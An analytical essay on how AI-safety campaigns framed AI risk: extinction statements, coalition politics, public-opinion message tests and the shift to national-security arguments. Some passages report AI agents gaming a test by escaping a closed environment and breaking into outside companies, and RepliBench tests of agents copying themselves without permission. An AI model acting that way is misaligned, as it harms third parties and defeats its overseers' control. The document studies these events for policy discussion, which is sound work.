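Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories did not have to say why extinction would be bad, so they could sign out of concern for the 8 billion people now alive or for the trillions who might follow them.

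Most people already fear pandemics and nuclear war, so comparing AI risk to them works without appealing to the far future. In CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, director Dan Hendrycks recalled that few people had worried about pandemics before Covid-19. He also mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. CAIS has since retitled its page *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which makes the most alarming part of the message more prominent.

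Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), written by a supporter, says the book's title means that probably "everyone on the planet literally dies". Nanda thought a 1% chance of extinction was enough to justify a career in AI safety, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares claim something close to certainty. A reader who believes them can conclude that companies should stop without estimating the future population. But the book's main claim gives little help to campaigners addressing people who think extinction is possible but unlikely.

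### Jobs, freedom and public consent

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all intellectual work. Its short introduction lists several concerns, starting with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", then losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then national security risks, and finally "even potential human extinction". Someone who worries about work or surveillance could support the ban without thinking extinction likely.

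The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A company that could prove its system safe would still need the public's consent, so democratic control is a separate part of the argument.

CAIS judged that no open letter on AI safety had attracted a broader group of signatories. They included five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The signatories disagreed about what the letter meant. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a comment quoted by The Daily Beast, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

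### How the incidents of 2026 changed the argument

Earlier campaigners had to rely on forecasts, expert opinion and small laboratory examples such as the system that ignored the moved coin. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had left a closed testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later suggested that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to prepare.

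"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after the disclosure. The employees who signed it wanted the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) gives a slightly later count of 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

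The letter opens with the hope that AI could create "a dramatically better future" and warns that companies may be close to automating AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it helped that the employees did not spell out the full existential threat. People could sign without accepting any particular view of the risks. Some critics suspected the signatories of advertising their products or seeking favourable regulation. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) answered that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who signed was sincere.

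Other insiders were blunter that September. Someone at Anthropic warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. An irreversible loss of control would also harm every later generation, but Christiano stressed how soon it might happen.

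In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two main reasons for slowing down, the July incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from such weak models about how powerful ones go wrong. He conceded that the July incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that were just as badly misaligned could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

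The main risks Amodei lists are loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, all of which threaten people now alive. He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". His argument for continuing to build AI is also based on benefits to living people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Amodei therefore wants to slow development without stopping it, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt. All three appeal to the interests of people now alive, but their proposals differ because they disagree about how likely disaster is and whether careful development can prevent it.

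The July incident supports the claim that AI agents can take serious actions their developers never asked for, outside a test environment and affecting people who never agreed to take part. It doesn't show how likely extinction is. Amodei starts from a real event that did minimal damage, but his step from there to a catastrophe is still a forecast.

In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee advanced AI. They wanted developers to cut models off from outside networks during tests, let independent observers supervise the tests, and report significant security incidents to a register. A University of Toronto professor said that fears about models escaping their test environments had directly prompted the letter, according to the Russian-language report *400 учёных потребовали международного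 надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). Yann LeCun, who did not sign, replied that the incidents were engineering failures and not evidence of an existential threat.

Even if LeCun is right, the scientists' requests make sense, since better isolation and reporting are normal remedies for engineering failures. Alberto made a similar point in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writing that it hardly mattered whether the cause was uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence. The cause matters much more for a ban on superintelligence, which is hard to justify if better engineering would solve the problem.

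### Do the new allies want to prevent extinction?

In January 2026, about 90 political, community and religious leaders met at a New Orleans hotel at the invitation of AI safety advocates. They included union representatives, progressive organisers, church leaders and supporters of Donald Trump. The hosts kept the guest list secret until people entered the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI published in March.

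The declaration's 33 principles include that developers must not exploit children through emotional attachment to chatbots, that AI should not replace family, friendship or faith communities, and that major changes to work and society need democratic support. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, introduced it by accusing AI companies of having already "harmed children and ruined lives", as Hardin (2026) reported in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. He then raised job losses and the concentration of power among a few billionaires.

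One principle in the declaration repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, although the word "extinction" does not appear in the text. Another would forbid AI development that could "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". This is close to the part of the definition of existential risk that concerns humanity's lost potential, but it describes the loss as one of self-government.

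The list of endorsers, which FLI published with *New Poll* (2026), shows how varied the coalition is:

- **Labour:** the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.
- **Religious groups:** the Congress of Christian Leaders and, as an individual, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals.
- **Child safety:** Parents RISE! and the Heat Initiative.
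- **Populists and consumer advocates:** Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Ralph Nader.
- **AI safety:** PauseAI, ControlAI and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

Among these allies, Bannon, Beck and Rice also signed the 2025 statement, which includes a warning about extinction. Others clearly have different reasons. Whittaker endorsed the declaration even though she had called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". The endorsers committed themselves only to "the spirit" of the principles, and the Project Liberty Institute said that some of the provisions on liability and competition needed more work. The coalition is therefore weak evidence that its members share a fear of extinction, though it is good evidence that they support a shared list of policies.

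This affects what the alliance can achieve. A ban on superintelligence would serve both a union worried about mass automation and a campaigner worried about human survival. But a government could require labels on chatbots, test them for harm to children and make developers liable, and still let companies build superintelligence. FLI's work with its new partners includes some of these narrower measures. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida state agencies to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companions. It was also spending up to $8 million on a "Protect What's Human" advertising campaign in five states.

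The coalition's picture of a good future also differs from the one in early longtermist writing. Its members condemn an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and they oppose designing AI systems that would deserve legal personhood. By contrast, Bostrom's largest estimate of the future lives that extinction would prevent counted only simulated minds.

Some campaigns still mention future generations. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies praised the declaration for offering a better future for "our families and every generation to come". The phrase expresses loyalty to children and descendants, which many people feel without estimating how many people might live over the next billion years. In 2024, FLI joined the Elders, a group of former world leaders, in calling for "long-view leadership on existential threats".

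### Campaigns at the end of 2026

On 30 November, Amodei proposed rules for AI legislation, including limits to stop AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He again cited both the benefits of AI for medicine and poverty reduction and the danger of losing control of it.

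According to *We Did Warn You*, a satirical newsletter post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published "People Must Remain in Control of the Future" on the same day. They proposed that developers agree to limit how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. Their title appeals to human control, as the Pro-Human Declaration does, though the two come from opposite sides of the dispute about AI companies.

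In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed a protest by outside activists at Anthropic on the day it sold shares to the public, along with lawsuits intended to make AI companies stop. Mowshowitz wrote that AI systems able to overthrow governments might or might not arrive within a year. That winter, FLI used the slogan "Fighting for a human future" on its home page and asked visitors to help make sure that AI "benefits all of us".

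## Which wording persuades the public?

Funders and campaigners chose their new language with very little evidence about how people would react to it. David Moss of Rethink Priorities pointed this out in November 2023. His team raised money for research, partly from Open Philanthropy, and published three pilot studies a year later.

In those studies, Rethink Priorities asked about 4,700 American and British adults how much they liked various names, ideas and causes. Longtermism did worst wherever it appeared, while AI safety and the reduction of global catastrophic risks did well.

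### Longtermism against other names

Rethink Priorities randomly split about 2,100 US adults into three groups of about 700. One group saw only names, such as "Longtermism", another saw only descriptions of the ideas, and the third saw both. Participants rated what they saw on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". Comparing the groups made it possible to distinguish dislike of a word from dislike of the idea behind it.

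Longtermism was unpopular in all three groups. Respondents picked it most often as their least favourite item and least often as their favourite. Most names scored lower without a description, largely because more people stayed neutral about terms they couldn't interpret. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well even without one, but "existential security" did not.

The other main comparison, with about 1,200 UK adults, was between broad ideas and specific causes. Everyone saw both names and descriptions. The table gives the average scores Rethink Priorities reported and its estimate of how many people would rate AI safety above each other item.

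| Item | Average score out of 7 | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Pandemic preparedness scored about as well as the top two, while effective altruism and action on climate change scored about the same as effective giving. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would pick effective giving, the next-lowest item, over longtermism if they had to choose. But longtermism's score of 4.75 is above the middle of the scale, so British respondents liked it slightly on average, though less than every other item.

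Respondents also said which topic they would most like to learn about. Global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety ranked highest, and longtermism again ranked last. Respondents liked pandemic preparedness, but few wanted to learn more about it, perhaps because Covid-19 had already made it familiar.

By these measures, Open Philanthropy chose well in 2023 with "Global Catastrophic Risks". The broad label was about as popular as AI safety, so a funder would gain little popularity by putting AI in its name instead.

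### Did people reject the idea or the description?

The American respondents who saw a description of longtermism read that it concerns a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" and that influencing this future is a key moral priority. The description of global catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technologies. People may respond better to concrete dangers than to abstract principles. Longtermism also did badly when respondents saw only its name, so the distant dates can't be the whole explanation, though the "-ism" may have put people off by sounding like an ideology.

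Rethink Priorities warned readers not to change their views much based on these pilots. The samples were too small to detect modest differences, and other descriptions might have produced other rankings. Each respondent also rated several items, which encourages comparison, whereas most people come across a name like "Longtermism Fund" by itself. Most importantly, the pilots measured liking, and someone can like AI safety without donating to it, working on it or supporting a law. Rethink Priorities hoped to run later experiments that would show each person a single realistic advert and let them express interest in joining a mailing list.

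Earlier tests gave a more favourable picture of concern for the future. In his 2022 reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill cited research by Rethink Priorities in which three messages had done best:

- The pandemic showed that people must prepare for other risks to "humanity's long-term future" too.
- The odds that "your children or grandchildren" will face one of several threats are uncomfortably high.
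- It is important to ensure a good future for "our children's children" and for the generations after them.

MacAskill concluded that longtermism and existential risk got similarly good reactions from the educated public. This is compatible with the later pilot results, because the pilots tested names and short definitions, while the earlier tests used whole messages. Rethink Priorities itself cautioned that some longtermist messages might still do better than messages about catastrophic risk. But people who respond warmly to a warning about grandchildren haven't necessarily accepted longtermism, because the warning concerns the next hundred years or so, and Greaves and MacAskill's far future only starts at about that point.

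The earlier tests also included no message about AI. When people said how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think this showed much. The two rounds of research agree more on what to call the danger. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did clearly better than "existential risk" in the earlier tests.

### Can anyone guess what will work?

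MacAskill thought it was easy to choose the wrong wording by reasoning alone. He contrasted "We care about future generations" with "We care about the unborn", which refer to much the same people but could get very different reactions.

Rethink Priorities tested people's intuitions by posting six questions about its pilots on Manifold, a site where users bet on predictions. The bettors gave their favoured answers a 62–72% chance, so about four of the six should have been right, but only two were. They correctly expected "longtermism" to lose to "existential risk reduction" and "existential security" to lose to "global catastrophic risk reduction". But they underestimated interest in the risks themselves, wrongly expecting British respondents to prefer effective giving to AI safety and to pandemic preparedness, and effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction. They also wrongly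 expected more curiosity about pandemics than about AI.

Six overlapping questions are a small sample, but later work also found, surprisingly, that phrases containing "do good better" or "doing good better" consistently did worse than the other phrases the Centre for Effective Altruism suggested testing. Rethink Priorities repeated the result in another study, according to the project's fundraising page on Manifund, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*.

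### Does it help to mention extinction?

The remaining pilot compared two descriptions of each of eight causes, one moderate and one more controversial. About 1,400 US adults took part, and about 700 saw each description. The moderate description of AI work was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The more controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that could lead to human extinction.

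People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but there was none for pandemics, even though the controversial description mentioned "the destruction of humanity". Mentioning the end of humanity therefore doesn't always reduce support. Only the moderate AI description mentioned regulation, so the pilot can't isolate the effect of the word "extinction".

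A separate survey gives a better idea of why some people resist the word. Rethink Priorities had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. In this sample, 31.2% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons into themes. Some people gave more than one reason.

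| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of those in the top row objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. The comparison conveys the scale of the danger, but it can also prompt people to rank AI against threats they already take seriously. Respondents also often mentioned climate change, which isn't in the statement. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who objected to the comparison might still support action on AI, since they had rejected only the claim that it belongs alongside the other dangers.

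One person who said "not yet" recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and another had a phone that couldn't reliably take dictation. Many seemed to think that nobody needed to worry about AI until it could cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that advocates explain why preparation has to start early, which they can do without claiming that the danger is close.

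None of these reasons concerns the moral worth of future people. Alexander had wanted arguments about AI to focus on whether the danger is real and how soon it might come, and the arguments over this statement mostly did. Nearly a third of the sample disagreed with the statement even though it left out longtermism's controversial premise.

Respondents gave these reasons in 2023, before the incidents of 2026. In a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults in September 2026, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The poll took place days after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, so some of the alarm may have been temporary.

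The answers a survey offers also affect how worried the public looks. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that when Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of people took it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, voters had four options and no neutral one; 71% chose "a big threat" or "concerning", and 29% chose "intriguing" or "exciting". All five surveys that Roser compared found more negative views than positive ones, so the wording affects the margin but not which view is more common.

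### Jobs and children

The most direct comparison of extinction with other dangers comes from advocates who think campaigners should talk about everyday harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and the least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The researchers combined these choices into a score for each message.

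Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

A low score on this test means that people found other messages more compelling, but the message might still work on its own. Three messages are also too few to judge a theme reliably. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist who made someone doubt reality, pulled down the average for mental health. A high score may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason to act politically, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

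Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages do badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers outside their own experience. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. If they are right about death, Alexander's "you and everyone you know" could put people off because it is personal. But they describe the existential messages as about diffuse, long-term threats, while his pitch is about a danger within the listener's lifetime. Neither their test nor Rethink Priorities' pilots compared a pitch like his with one about future generations.

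Campaigners may be able to combine current harms and future catastrophe in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants registered their reactions to messages about AI risk. One story worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to a real incident that July in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and only then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how common these reactions are.

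### Does talk of extinction distract from current harms?

Critics worry instead that talk of extinction may persuade the public so well that people become less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about current harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them uniform. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how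 likely it was to do so within ten years, or how serious the effects would be.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause current harms didn't fall, and in one experiment they rose slightly. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause current harms than existential ones.

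The May 2024 experiment produced one result that points the other way. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard of significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. The larger June experiment, in which each person rated every statement instead of one per category, found no such drop. The June result deserves more weight, but the evidence is not entirely consistent.

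The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Critics also worry about how legislators, journalists and funders use their limited time and money, and a survey of readers can't settle that concern.

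The participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of current harms. Many people probably don't picture human extinction when they rate such statements, or they use the top of the scale for anything very bad, so similar ratings don't necessarily mean that participants consider the end of humanity about as serious as biased software.

### Worry without priority

Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seldom consider it a top political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, so only about 2% did both. The poll came before the July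 incident, which may have changed voters' priorities.

Support for particular policies is much broader. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. In an October poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 Americans said keeping AI under human control was very or extremely important. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but slightly fewer than half said it of competing with China.

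Most Americans already think AI should have limits, so advocates of AI safety need to make the issue matter enough to affect how people vote or what they demand from politicians. The message tests give only indirect evidence about how to do this. Trippenbach and colleagues looked for messages that would move people to act, but they recorded which messages respondents chose in a survey, not what they did afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their outcomes, but their article focuses on how people rated the risks.

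## How did AI risk become a national-security argument?

From 2023 on, governments and some advocates of AI safety increasingly described advanced AI as a threat to national security. Officials decide much of AI policy, and they have a duty to protect their country, but few have reason to study the moral worth of future people. The national-security argument is a present-generation argument because it appeals to the safety of citizens alive today, but it differs from the argument that AI could kill everyone.

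Someone who calls a problem a national-security threat usually claims that it endangers the state, that defence and intelligence agencies should help deal with it, and that governments must act quickly and perhaps in secret. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how a speaker presents something as a threat to a group's survival and, if the audience agrees, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would rule out. They called this process "securitization".

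The case for slowing AI down depends a lot on whether the speaker is worried about all of humanity or one country. If people lose control of a superintelligent system, Americans and Chinese could die alike, so each government benefits when the other is careful, and both have a reason to slow down together. But a government may also fear that a rival will build the system first and use it to dominate everyone else, which gives it a reason to hurry.

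### What governments put in writing

The table compares five official texts and agreements.

| Text or agreement | Main dangers | Loss of control? | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Cyberattacks, misuse of biotechnology, disinformation, bias | Yes | Countries together, including China |
| UK AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Not in the announcement, but in a letter to Parliament | The institute, with defence and crime agencies |
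| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, rivals' AI | No | US agencies, with companies that volunteer |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | Yes | The companies themselves |
| US–China dialogue (September–November 2026) | Misunderstandings, serious incidents, military use | Yes | The two governments |

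Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted. The declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It attributes the danger partly to misuse and partly to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also calls bias, privacy and fairness critically important issues.

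The countries promised to share research and build safety policies, and they called many of the risks "inherently international". They didn't mention national security, extinction or future generations. Of the five, the declaration comes closest to an appeal to everyone's survival, because it treats a catastrophe as a problem that rival countries share.

Britain had also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists a new criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The team's subjects included the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

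The institute lost any role in bias or freedom of speech. The Bletchley countries had raised bias as a concern alongside catastrophe, but Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee that other programmes in his department dealt with it, and that the new name matched what the public expected of such an institute.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was more critical in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It saw a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses of their own and could put the country at risk. On this view, an institute that helps the armed forces adopt AI might add to the dangers it is supposed to measure.

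The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet most of the centre's new duties concern national security. Its new tasks are to assess rivals' AI systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

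Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In 2025, it was much easier for advocates to show how AI might help someone attack a network than to show that a future system would escape human control. The Commerce Department mentioned covert behaviour only when discussing adversaries' AI, although a misaligned American system could also conceal its aims.

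Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) described a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards and had reason to defend the centre's survival.

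Later events partly support MacKenzie. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI assess early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. But the centre is small. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

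### Did Britain stop studying loss of control?

Kyle's announcement in Munich was almost entirely about people misusing AI. But in his letter ten days later, he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and told Parliament that "we cannot afford to ignore them".

The institute kept working on the subject, and in April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can copy themselves and keep running without permission. The best systems could rent computing power and write programs that spread to other machines, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. In July the institute announced the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for research on keeping AI systems aligned and under control.

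The clearest evidence came in November 2026, when the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

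Some of the evidence came from the institute's security work, in which researchers had measured the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete alone. That length was doubling every eight months, then every five months or less by February 2026, and faster still with later models, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The skills that help a criminal break into a network could also help an AI agent escape from a test, so a cyber test can inform both concerns. These examples show that the institute kept loss of control on its agenda, but not what share of its staff or money went to the problem before and after it changed its name.

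Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He plans to seek an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The proposal is close to the cooperation that the Bletchley countries promised, although the institute that advises Burnham has "security" in its name.

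### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Some AI safety advocates had made the security argument before either institute changed its name. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the FTX Future Fund until its team resigned in 2022, and later worked on alignment at OpenAI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about AI and American security.

Aschenbrenner estimated that better chips and larger investments were increasing the computing power behind leading models by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms added about as much again, for a combined tenfold increase each year. He expected this growth, along with improvements that let models use tools and work for longer, to make AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Millions of copies of such a system could then do AI research, make a decade of progress in a year or less, and produce superintelligence.

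He thought that a country with superintelligence even a year or two ahead of its rivals could gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps enough to disable their nuclear deterrent. But he believed American AI companies guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal them. He therefore wanted far stricter security at the companies, and he expected the US government to take charge of a national AI project by 2027 or 2028.

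Safety was part of Aschenbrenner's argument. If the United States led by two years rather than two months, its developers could spend some of that time making their systems safe instead of having to rush through the most dangerous stage. He also hoped that a strong American position would let the government offer China a deal in which China would share the peaceful benefits and both countries would limit the spread of the technology.

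The plan works only if a government that has gained a lead is willing to give up some of it. The pressure to stay ahead may persist, since a national project would employ people whose job is to do that. A large American project could also prompt China to start its own, which would shrink the lead. Aschenbrenner answered that China would race anyway once its leaders understood what AGI could do. American restraint alone would then achieve little, but if he was wrong, his advice could help cause the race he expected.

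Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The recommendation shows that an official body could take AGI seriously and accept Aschenbrenner's urgency while leaving out his concern about alignment, though it doesn't prove that the commissioners got the idea from him.

### Deterrence by sabotage

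Another group of advocates used national security to argue against a crash programme. The authors of *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) were Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They based their plan on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. They called their version "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. It works as follows:

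1. A state starts a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals feel threatened whether the project succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the state could dominate them. If its developers lose control, the system could endanger everyone.
3. The rivals can interfere. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, go on to attack power supplies or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.
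4. The state expects this, so it sees that a bid for dominance would probably cost it an expensive project and might start a war.
5. It therefore gives up the bid, and its rivals leave its ordinary AI work alone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the great powers were already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they wanted states to be clear about what they would attack and in what order, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow some inspection of each other's projects. The rest of their strategy was to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to strengthen American manufacturing of chips and drones. They opposed a new Manhattan Project because rivals would notice a huge facility in the desert and could easily attack it.

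The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several ways. A government can hardly mistake a nuclear attack, but the training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other. Rivals who strike too early would be attacking ordinary commercial research, but if they wait too long, the developers may already have copied the finished model to other sites. Nuclear retaliation also remains possible after an attack, whereas sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds.

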